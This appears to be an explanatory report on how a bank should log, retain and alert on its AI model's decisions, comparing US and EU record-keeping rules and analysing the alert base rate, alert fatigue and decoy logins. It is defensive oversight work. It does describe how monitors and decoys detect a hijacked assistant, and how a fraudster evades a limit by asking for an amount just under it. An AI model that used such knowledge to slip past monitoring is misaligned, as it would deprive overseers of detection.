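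The best argument for privacy is that every safeguard on a stored conversation depends on how people behave later. An administrator can misuse a key, a thief can steal it, and a court can override a deletion policy. Not storing the conversation avoids all these risks. When it is stored, customers bear the risks, and the ChatGPT users who tried to object couldn't get a hearing.

However, whoever decides when logs are deleted also decides what evidence survives. If a bank's assistant gives a customer disastrous advice about a loan and the bank deletes the conversation after 30 days, she has only her memory against a company that can say its records show nothing unusual. The bank could also say it deleted the conversation to protect her privacy, even though the deletion protects the bank too. John Strand, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag, adds that organisations already log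 emails and database transactions for security and accountability, and sees no reason to treat AI differently.

That comparison holds for the short record, which resembles the transaction data a bank keeps anyway. It is weaker for the content of conversations, because people tell an assistant things they would never put in a payment instruction. The serious disagreement is about keeping the content of ordinary conversations after the first few weeks, when no check has flagged them and no money has moved. The bank should delete most of these, even though it will lose some evidence of harm. It can reduce that loss by telling customers the deletion date and letting them download their conversations or ask the bank to keep them. A complaint should stop the deletion automatically, since the customer may not know that the evidence is about to be deleted.

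## What do regulated industries and AI law require to be recorded?

A company that runs a customer-service assistant can mostly choose what to log and when to delete it. US mortgage lenders, stockbrokers, drug makers and hospitals have less freedom, because the law determines which of their activities they must record. All four sets of rules cover ordinary activity as well as refusals and errors, but for different reasons and in very different amounts of detail.

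### Mortgage applications

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) dates from 1975, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes the detailed rules. Under CFPB's *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, a lender has to collect data each year on the applications it receives, the loans it makes and the loans it buys from other lenders. OMB.report's *HMDA Reporting, Recordkeeping and Disclosure requirement*, a government filing from 2014, lists the codes for what became of each application:

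- the lender made the loan;
- the lender approved it but the applicant didn't accept;
- the lender denied it;
- the applicant withdrew;
- the lender closed the file because it was incomplete.

Further codes cover purchased loans and preapprovals, where a lender commits to a loan before the customer has found a house.

One purpose of the Act is to help identify discriminatory lending, which is why the approved applications have to be there. The withdrawn ones matter as well. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

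| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 100 | 100 |
| Withdrawn | 50 | 200 |
| Loan made | 850 | 700 |

The denial rates are identical, so a regulator who saw only denials and totals would find nothing odd. If she also saw the withdrawals, she could ask why applicants in group B withdrew four times as often. Perhaps they found cheaper loans elsewhere, or the lender took weeks to answer their questions.

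The best-known use of the data is a study by Munnell and colleagues (1996), economists who worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. In the HMDA records they started from, black and Hispanic applicants were more than twice as likely as white applicants to be turned down. The records' main weakness was that they didn't include credit histories, so they couldn't show whether race was the cause. When the economists collected the missing facts from lenders, they found that race still affected the outcome, but much less. They needed the evidence behind each decision to interpret the HMDA data.

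Lenders now report more of that evidence, including the applicant's credit score and debts relative to income. Many must also name the software they used to assess the application, known as an automated underwriting system, and report its result. An analyst can therefore compare the software's recommendation with the lender's decision and count how often staff overruled it and for which applicants. Smaller lenders are exempt from some of these items, after years of complaints about the cost of reporting.

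The data that lenders report leaves out some people who ask about a loan. Lenders report a preapproval request only if they deny it, if they approve it and the applicant doesn't accept, or if it leads to a home purchase loan, so they don't report a request that the customer drops halfway. They also don't report people whom a loan officer talks out of applying. An AI assistant that answers "you probably wouldn't qualify" could discourage thousands of people in the same way, which would lower the lender's reported denial rate.

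### Orders to buy and sell shares

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators had to assemble records from many exchanges and brokers to find out what had happened, and published their main report almost five months later. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail.

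The rule covers orders in listed shares and options from the moment a customer or broker originates them. It requires a separate timestamped report each time a broker passes the order on, someone changes or cancels it, or it results in a trade. Most orders never lead to a trade, so most of the trail records routine activity.

A trader might place an order to sell 50,000 shares, wait for other people to lower their prices in response, buy 2,000 shares at the lower price and cancel the large order. This is illegal if the trader never meant to sell the 50,000 shares, but a record of completed trades would show only a small purchase that looks legal. The law requires records of orders as well as trades because a trader can mislead the market with an order that is never filled.

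The trail also has to connect reports from different firms. A single order can pass through two brokers and an exchange, each with its own numbering, and the central database links their reports into one history. The bank has the same problem when its assistant hands a payment to another company's agent, but nobody requires the two companies to use compatible identifiers.

SEC staff used the trail in their 2021 report on GameStop, a retailer whose shares had soared that January, to count how many individual accounts traded the stock each day. Exchanges' own trading records could not have provided that count because they identify brokers rather than the brokers' customers.

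Critics have objected to both the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail and the personal data it held. By 2025 its yearly budget was above $200 million, far more than the SEC had expected when it approved the plan. In July of that year, a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing the cost, partly because the SEC had let the exchanges pass all of it on to brokers without properly justifying this. Trade groups had also argued for years that a database of almost everyone who invests in US shares would be irresistible to thieves. The SEC largely gave way on personal data in February 2025, when it dropped the requirement to report ordinary investors' names, addresses and years of birth. A code still connects the orders that one customer places through different brokers.

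An investigator can follow a customer's orders without knowing who the customer is, and can ask the broker for a name once she has a reason to. This arrangement seems good for AI logs too.

### Test results and other records about medicines

Drug makers must keep records for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 regulation, sets conditions for keeping them electronically. It requires secure, computer-generated, timestamped audit trails that show when people create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information.

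Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of tablets that should contain at least 95% of the stated dose, and the instrument measures 94%. A technician adjusts the calculation, which raises the result to 96%, and the batch passes. The adjustment may be a legitimate correction of a badly drawn baseline. The regulation doesn't forbid it, but requires both results and the time of the change to remain visible so that an inspector can ask for the reason.

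Creating a record counts as an action, so the audit trail covers a test that passed the first time as well as one that somebody altered. FDA inspectors have repeatedly found laboratories that reran a test until it passed and then reported only the last result. That result was a real measurement, but the reporting was fraudulent because the laboratory had deleted or left out the failures.

An AI application can create the same false impression even if nobody intends to deceive. If the software overwrites the earlier verdict each time a refund request is checked, five refusals followed by an approval look like a single approval. The rule means that the bank records a reversed refund as a new entry and leaves the original unchanged.

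The Part 11 provision on audit trails doesn't cover viewing a record, because viewing doesn't change it. Companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it describes, which for the production records of most medicines means one year after the batch's expiry date.

Companies complained that compliance cost too much and discouraged them from adopting new technology. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would interpret the regulation narrowly and would not normally enforce some of its provisions, including the one on audit trails, while it reconsidered them. Companies still had to follow the underlying rules on reliable records. The episode illustrates a risk of uniform requirements. A firm that must keep the same detailed history for a trivial document as for a failed safety test will spend much of its effort on the trivial document.

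### Access to health records

Hospitals often worry most about people who look at patients' files without changing anything. A hospital's software lets a nurse open a celebrity's file, for example, because nurses need access to patients' files. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information, therefore covers activity in general, requiring hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information. A separate provision requires them to review records of activity regularly, and gives audit logs and access reports as examples.

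The rule doesn't list any fields or say that the hospital must log every permitted access. But a hospital that logged only failed logins would find it hard to claim that it had recorded activity in its systems, because almost all misuse by staff involves a successful login.

Memorial Healthcare System in Florida agreed to pay $5.5 million in 2017 after somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's practice to open patients' records every day for a year. The breach affected the records of about 80,000 people. The software treated each access as permitted. Government investigators faulted the organisation for failing to review its records of system activity regularly, even though it had identified this as a risk for several years. The case shows that recording permitted accesses and reviewing those records are separate duties, though companies tend to merge them.

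Patients have a limited right to see these records. They can ask who received their information, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and running the hospital, which are the great majority. In 2011, the government proposed giving patients a report of everyone who had opened their electronic record. Hospitals objected that the work would be enormous and few patients would want the report, and the government never adopted the proposal.

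HIPAA requires covered organizations to keep written policies and records of certain required actions and assessments for six years. It sets no separate period for raw access logs, and whether the six-year rule applies to them is debatable. Many hospitals keep the logs for six years to be safe.

### What Article 12 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is closer to HIPAA than to the other three regimes, because it sets purposes for the log and leaves most of the content to the organisation. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, whose AI safety components can be high-risk. An assistant that refunds duplicate fees probably isn't high-risk, but if the bank uses the same model to assess people for loans, that use is high-risk.

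Article 12 has three paragraphs, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*. The system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. This refers to the period in which the system can write logs, and doesn't mean that anybody has to keep them for the whole of that time. The logging must also "enable the recording of events relevant for" three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody may have substantially modified it;
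- helping the provider, the body that develops the system, to monitor it after sale;
- helping the deployer, the body that uses it, to monitor its operation.

The third paragraph sets minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification systems, which usually recognise people's faces at a distance. These systems have to log the start and end of each period of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

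This is the only place where Article 12 specifies the contents of a log, and it doesn't require a record of comparisons that found no match. Suppose a camera at a station compares 50,000 faces with a watchlist and finds 12 matches. The log must include the 12 images that matched, but it doesn't have to include the other 49,988 or the total number of faces compared. If the system failed to recognise a wanted person, her image would be among those 49,988, so nobody could use the minimum log to find the miss or estimate how often misses happen.

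This is because a complete log would record everyone who used the station, which is the kind of surveillance the Act tries to limit. The provider can instead measure misses by having volunteers on the watchlist walk past the camera and counting how many the system recognises. Recording allowed decisions is usually the best way to find a check's mistakes, but here it would do more harm than most of those mistakes.

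### Does every allowed decision have to be in the log?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging of "relevant" events, but the Act doesn't define the term. The article doesn't require every decision to be logged or limit the log to refusals and errors, which leaves unclear whether allowed decisions must be recorded.

There is a strong case for logging a lending model's approvals as well as its refusals. The risks the Act is concerned with include risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. As with mortgage data, a log of refusals alone can't reveal discrimination, so approvals are relevant if one purpose of the log is to identify that risk.

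A provider could argue that relevance doesn't imply a full record of each case. Monthly totals by group might reveal the same disparity with far less personal data, which EU data protection law favors. But totals only allow comparisons that somebody planned in advance. A short record of each approval, with the full evidence for a sample, would probably satisfy both laws better than full records of every case or totals alone.

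The reply is more convincing for other systems. If a high-risk system sorts thousands of sensor readings a second in a machine, and each reading is harmless by itself, permanently recording every one has little benefit.

Outside biometrics, Article 12 also doesn't require logs to record the model's version, the inputs or the deciding rule. It doesn't require tamper-evident storage either. Other articles deal with human oversight and cybersecurity, but a log that barely satisfies Article 12 may contain neither a hash chain nor any proof that a person looked at the case. Article 12 governs how the system is built, so a deployer that turned logging off would more likely break the duty in Article 26 to follow the provider's instructions than Article 12 itself.

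### How far the draft standards settle it

The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for technical standards that turn articles like this one into engineering requirements. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, authorities assume that a company following it complies with the articles it covers unless somebody shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity").

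ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard for logging in AI systems generally, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European version of that draft. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft from May 2026, is written for Article 12 of the EU AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical matters. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this division of labour as deliberate, with prEN 18229-1 supplying the link to the Act that creates the presumption of conformity.

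ISO/IEC 24970 doesn't require a record of every allowed decision. The 2025 draft repeats the Act's wording about "events relevant for" identifying risks, then makes risk the main test for which events the system must detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it must log. A provider can therefore leave out an event it considers relevant if logging it isn't an effective and efficient way to manage the risk.

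The draft treats ordinary activity as something a system may log. The events that trigger an entry include a user's request and its outcome, as well as software errors, unusual inputs and possible attacks. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, also describes routine system activity as one context for logging, but the required contents it lists for an entry mostly concern failures: error codes, severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks and recovery. These fields would work very well for recording a check that broke down, but would be less help to someone who wants to know why the system approved a particular loan.

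The draft adds a duty to give reasons. The provider's technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. It must also justify any limits on logging due to privacy or lack of storage, and specify what happens if, for example, the log's memory fills up. A lender's AI supplier that logs only refusals would have to explain in writing why approvals don't matter for detecting discrimination. It is much easier for an auditor to challenge a written reason than to prove that something should have been logged.

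The best argument for recording more than the criteria seem to require is in the draft's introduction. According to the introduction, people can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is relevant changes over time. If so, a selection made before launch will leave out some events that later turn out to matter. The European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log, which improves future logs but can't recover events that were never logged.

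ISO/IEC 24970 also allows a system to vary how often it logs, for example by logging more often during a cyberattack. This is sensible as long as the log includes the frequency in use at each moment, just as a sampled record needs to include its sampling probability.

The European draft's definition of an event also includes "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". If the bank's policy requires a member of staff to review each loan refusal and nobody does, the system can log the missing review as an event. It can do the same for a check that should have run but didn't.

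The draft defines traceability more narrowly than the usual meaning of an audit trail. It says Article 12 requires logs to give a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. A regulator or provider should be able to use them to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Verifying this would not necessarily explain to an applicant why the bank refused her a loan on 12 March. The system might have been the right version, used for its intended purpose, and still have used the wrong income figure for her.

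The provider also has to choose a level of traceability based on the kind of harm the system could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify it and attribute it to a cause, which could take many years for a medical device whose effects appear slowly. This requirement is the most useful addition in the draft, because a fixed retention period could end before anyone discovers the harm.

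According to Smith, neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, so its text may differ from the 2025 draft, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The German standards institute DIN lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. CEN has scheduled prEN 18229-1 for 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 for 14 June 2027. If both dates hold, providers of lending and hiring systems will have about six months with the finished standards before the logging duties begin.

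### Six months of logs

Providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs within their control for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it, according to Baig and Kazmi's summary in *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a matching duty. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

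Six months is a short time to keep logs when people discover harm slowly. An applicant who is refused a loan in January may only learn in September that her neighbour, with the same income, got one. Anthropic took more than six months to find the January 2026 incident in its own tests. A lender that wants to investigate complaints properly should read "appropriate to the intended purpose" as requiring it to keep logs for years.

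The six-month period may hardly matter for a bank. Deployers subject to EU financial services law on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documents that law already requires, so a bank has to look up its retention period in financial law. Article 19 has an equivalent rule for providers. A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance also counts as having fulfilled the Act's duty to monitor the system.

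The phrase "under their control" is a bigger problem because it can split the record of one decision between two companies. Suppose a bank uses a lending model that runs on its supplier's servers. The bank controls the record of what its staff did with each recommendation, the supplier controls the record of how the model produced it, and each has to keep its own part. The two retention articles don't require a common identifier, so after six months there may be two complete logs that nobody can match up. The bank has to settle this in its contract with the supplier.

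The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the Commission's AI Office order operators under its direct supervision to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order can preserve records that still exist when it arrives. The amendment allows fines for operators that disobey or supply incorrect or misleading information.

### When the duties start, and for which systems

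The logging duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for systems under Annex I. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, such as lending and hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the product laws in Annex I. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both dates above the article's text.

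Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. For example, a bank that starts using a lending model on 1 December 2027 and doesn't change its design has no duty to log under Article 12, but a competitor that starts two days later has that duty. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the designs change.

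AI products change constantly, so many companies won't be able to rely on this for long. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change and correcting a prompt probably wouldn't, but many changes are harder to classify. A company that claims it doesn't have to keep logs therefore needs a dated record of its versions and configuration changes to show that none of them was significant.

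### Other AI laws that require logs

Most AI laws outside the EU require assessments, notices or incident reports rather than records of individual decisions. California's employment regulations come closest to a general duty to record decisions. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, for at least four years, along with other personnel records. An employer needs data on both the people it hired and those it rejected, because discrimination claims depend on comparing them.

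China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, include a much narrower logging duty. A service may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep logs of who received it for at least six months. Logging only these exceptions is reasonable here, because ordinary output carries its label and an unlabelled file can't be traced any other way.

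### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who and what it covers | What goes into the record | Are favourable or uneventful cases included? | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA | US mortgage lenders above certain sizes | Each application's outcome, with data on the applicant and the loan | Yes, including withdrawn and incomplete applications | At least 3 years for the lender's annual register |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders in US listed shares and options | Origin, routing, changes, cancellations and trades | Yes, including orders that never trade | At least 5 years under Rule 613 |
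| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records that FDA rules require | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when, with earlier entries still visible | Yes, but not viewing | As long as the underlying record |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems with electronic health information | In practice yes; no explicit list | 6 years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs |
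| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Not specified | At least 6 months, with separate rules for financial firms |
| EU AI Act, biometric minimum | Remote biometric identification | Periods of use, database, matched inputs, people who verified | Inputs without a match not required | At least 6 months |
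| ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | AI systems whose makers choose to follow it | Events selected by risk, with written reasons for the selection | Possible, but not required in every case | No fixed period; set by law and purpose |
| California employment rules | Employers that use automated decision systems | Data from those systems | Yes | At least 4 years |

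## When does an alert on a single event work, and when does it fail?

A record of a harmful refund can't help the customer until somebody reads it, and sometimes the bank has only minutes to act. An alert is a notice sent to get a person to look at something immediately. A single-event alert is sent when one decision meets a condition, such as a risk score of 0.60 or more. The bank's check already flags decisions that score this high, so the bank could alert a member of staff each time.

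Staff would then get about 1,009 alerts on an average day, of which 9.5 would concern real harm. Reviewing every alert, at five minutes each, would be full-time work for ten or eleven people.

### How often is an alert right?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged decision is harmful. The vertical bar means "given":

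P(harmful | flagged) = P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) ÷ [P(harmful) × P(flagged | harmful) + P(harmless) × P(flagged | harmless)]

The bank's base rate is 0.0001, and its check flags 95% of harmful decisions and 1% of harmless ones:

(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0094

About 1 alert in 106 is right, because there are nearly 10,000 harmless decisions for every harmful one and the check wrongly flags about 100 of them. A flag is still informative, since only 1 in 10,000 decisions overall is harmful.

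| | Alerts a day | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check as it is | 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| It catches all harm | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| Harm becomes ten times as common | 1,094 | 95 | 8.7% |
| Both of the last two changes | 195 | 95 | 49% |

Detecting every harmful decision would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. A tenfold cut in false positives would raise that share as much as a tenfold rise in harm, but the first would leave staff with a tenth of the work, while the second would mean the bank is under attack. For half its alerts to be correct at the present base rate, the bank would need a check that wrongly flags only about one in 10,500 harmless decisions.

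Axelsson (2000) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. If a detector caught both attacks but also raised 100 false alarms a day, only 2% of its alarms would be right. For two in three alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. At that false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be right if the detector caught only 70% of attacks. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than their ability to recognise attacks does. He expected no improvement, because faster computers produce more harmless events to check and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

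The bank can reduce false alerts by running a second check, one that uses more computing, on flagged decisions only. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% this way. Suppose the bank's second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Staff would get about 59 alerts a day, and one in seven would be correct. The second check would also wrongly dismiss about one correct flag a day. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar models.

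### What do people do when most alerts are wrong?

Axelsson thought that most people would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. He based this on research in power stations, mills and ships, since nobody had tested it on security staff. The problem is usually called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, still lists the low base rate among its main causes.

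Hospitals provide large-scale evidence because their prescribing software records both the alert and the response. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where about 5.1 million prescribed medicines led to 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per medicine. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% they recorded no reason. Reviewers assessed 307 alerts and found that the wrongly overridden ones were most often about drug allergies, where a mistake can cause anaphylactic shock.

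If 95% of alerts are pointless, overriding them is correct, so a 95% override rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether overrides were appropriate in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Although the alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant warnings, prescribers accepted only 40% of the 24,849 that appeared from 2009 to 2011. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Prescribers who overrode less often may have made fewer such mistakes.

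Security teams have even noisier alerts than the bank. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has a security team of nine. Between 2018 and 2022 the team got 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. There were even fewer attacks than such alerts, because one attack can cause many. One intruder's login attempts from a captured server produced 1,069. Yet 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period were invisible to the network monitoring.

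About half of the centre's alerts were benign triggers, alerts that correctly detected their condition but had an innocent explanation. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security centres. One described a customer that sells drop tables, presumably folding tables. Each sale sets off a database attack alert because "drop table" is also a database command. The 99% in the title was one analyst's figure, and the researchers attribute most of it to benign triggers. A more accurate check won't remove these alerts unless it also has the missing context, such as the customer's catalogue.

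Analysts can also dismiss an alert correctly without understanding it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases based on real alarms from their own security centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The study was small and covered only one centre. Wrong explanations matter if a team uses them to write exceptions to its rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that exceptions added to silence false positives accumulate and persist. If the bank exempts joint accounts because a reviewer wrongly blamed them for a week of false alerts, fraudsters can use joint accounts without triggering that alert until somebody removes the exemption. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry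 date.

These studies don't show whether false alerts themselves make people's judgement worse. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this on 51 people recruited through a US university's computing courses, mailing lists and IT security office. Each participant judged 50 simulated alerts about logins from two distant cities.

| | Half the alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
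|---|---|---|
| Real attacks recognised (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| All alerts judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |

Most of the drop from 80% to 33% follows from the base rate rather than from worse judgement. The group with fewer false alerts recognised roughly 80% of the attacks and wrongly escalated roughly 20% of the false alerts. With the same error rates, the other group would have been right in only about 40% of its escalations, because it had 7 real attacks and 43 false alerts. Bayes' rule therefore applies to the people who review alerts as well as to the check.

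The extra time matters, but the sessions lasted about an hour, so they couldn't show what happens after months of false alerts. The experiment also didn't test a false alert rate as high as the bank's 99%. At that level, according to the same paper, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people did recognise fewer malicious emails.

### When one event contains too little information

Even a perfect reviewer can't tell an honest event from a fraudulent one when the two look the same. Suppose a customer tells the assistant that a cash machine paid out £20 too little and asks for the money. An honest customer and a fraudster can write the same message. If 1 in 10,000 people who make this claim is a fraudster, then after reading the message, the reviewer still knows only that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this customer is one.

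Now suppose that somebody makes the claim 20 times in a month. Say that one in five fraudsters does this, compared with one in a million honest claimants. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.0001 × 0.2) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) = 0.95

The chance of fraud is now about 95%, although the twentieth message may be identical to the first.

Different events can also be informative together. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic. Each may be too ordinary for an alert, but all three on one computer within a day might mean that malware is sending data out.

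They also measured how much the surrounding events help to tell real alerts from false ones, using eight sets of alerts. When they ranked alerts only by the severity of the rule that triggered them, a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. When they added information such as how many different rules had fired close together, the figure rose to 92%. Most of the data came from test environments, so a company's gain may differ.

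### Which single events deserve an alert?

Alerts can be worth sending even if most are wrong, as long as the correct ones can prevent enough harm. Suppose five minutes of a reviewer's time costs £3. An alert with a 0.94% chance of being right is worth sending if it could prevent a loss of more than about £320, since 0.94% of £320 is £3. By this test, the bank shouldn't send an alert for a flagged £35 refund but should send one for a flagged £4,000 transfer. The calculation assumes that the reviewer takes the hundredth alert as seriously as the first and still has time to stop the payment. The hospital studies are a reason to doubt the first assumption.

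An alert on a single event works best when the event should never happen. For example, the bank can plant a decoy, such as a fake administrator's login in a document that the assistant can read. The login opens nothing and no task requires it, so an attempt to use it suggests that somebody has taken control of the assistant or is looking for a way in. Breaching a hard limit is another such event. If the ledger shows a £500 refund without the approval required for refunds above £100, a control has failed.

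Beznosov notes in the university lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) that rules for things that shouldn't happen usually have very few false positives but detect only known attacks. A fraudster who knows the bank's limit will ask for an amount just under it, such as £99.

Harmless activity can trigger decoys too. One of the six cases in the study by Moosmann and colleagues was a scheduled security scan, and a similar scan might try the fake login. Suppose this happens once in every 10 million decisions, or every 100 days, and a real intruder uses the decoy once a year. Nearly four in five alerts would be false, but the bank would get fewer than five a year and could investigate each one thoroughly. Axelsson feared that staff would ignore an alarm that was usually false, even if they had time to investigate every case. That seems less likely when an alert comes every eleven weeks and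 may mean that an intruder is inside the bank.

An alert on a broader condition can also work if it rarely fires. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs in five months, or about seven a day.

### Blocking and alerting

A block stops an action, while an alert tells a person about it. The bank can do either, both or neither:

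| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A refund outside the policy | An attempt to use the decoy login |
| Allowed | An ordinary £35 refund | A £500 refund without approval |

A wrongly blocked refund hurts a customer, while a false alert wastes staff time. The bank may tolerate 1,000 wrong blocks a day if customers can easily reach a person, but 1,000 false alerts a day would overwhelm its reviewers. It can therefore set separate thresholds, for example by blocking refunds that score 0.60 or more and sending alerts only for those above 0.95.

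Many alerts about blocked actions are unnecessary because the software has already dealt with the problem. In two of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, analysts got an alarm even though the software had blocked a suspicious connection or quarantined an infected file.

The decoy login is different because a blocked attempt still needs investigating. Blocking it protects the account, but somebody has to find out how the intruder managed to read the document that contained the login.

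In 2013, a new security tool at the US retailer Target detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details, as Alahmadi and colleagues recount. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned this feature off, so it only raised an alert. Security teams often turn off such features because they don't trust a tool with many false positives to interrupt the business.

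However, automatic blocking can work for some alerts. In 2020, the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied introduced a router that could block the internet addresses behind certain alerts without waiting for a person.

A middle course is for the software to stop an action until somebody deliberately overrides it. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes how Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required a password to override alerts about dangerous drug combinations. A password makes it harder to dismiss a warning by reflex, but if warnings appear too often, people will presumably type the password by reflex too.

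If the bank blocks actions without sending alerts, it still has to record and count the blocked actions. Otherwise an attacker looking for a weakness could make 500 refused attempts without anybody noticing. The bank can send one alert when the number of refusals becomes unusual.

### How to choose

Whether to alert on a single event depends on how severe the harm is, whether the bank can reverse it, what share of alerts are correct and how much time the bank has to act. If the assistant tells a stranger a customer's balance, the harm is done as soon as the stranger reads the reply, so an alert is too late and only a block will help. If harm builds up over days, the bank can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for security signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the system useless.

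The bank might choose as follows:

| Event | Severity | Reversible? | Share of alerts right | Time to act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the decoy login | High | No, if the intruder copies data | Perhaps 1 in 5, but very few alerts | Minutes | Block and alert |
| £500 refund without approval | Medium | Often | High | Hours | Alert |
| Flagged £4,000 transfer | High | Rarely | About 1% | Until the money leaves | Hold and alert |
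| Reply that may disclose a balance | High | No | About 1% | None after sending | Block without an alert |
| Flagged £35 refund | Low | Usually | About 1% | Days | Block without an alert and watch for patterns |

The bank should measure the share of correct alerts before it relies on a new condition, for example by running the condition in record-only mode for a month. A month will probably produce no cases for a decoy login, so the bank has to decide whether to rely on that condition based on the severity of the harm and the small number of alerts it expects.

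## How is a sustained pattern detected and acted on?

A single flagged £35 refund isn't worth an alert, but a lasting rise in flagged refunds may be. A pattern alert goes out when many decisions, taken together, meet a condition. The bank first has to choose which decisions to count together and how to add them up over time.

Suppose the refund tool gets 1,000 calls an hour and the check flags 10 of them on average. One afternoon the average rises to 15 and stays there, with no change in the bank's other tools.

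### Which decisions belong together?

Across all its tools, the bank makes about 4,200 decisions an hour, and the check flags about 42 of them. The number of flags typically varies by six or seven through chance alone. If the refund tool's flags rise by half, from 10 to 15 an hour, the total only goes from 42 to 47, and nobody would notice.

A grouping key is the field that determines which records the software counts together. Each key reveals some patterns and hides others:

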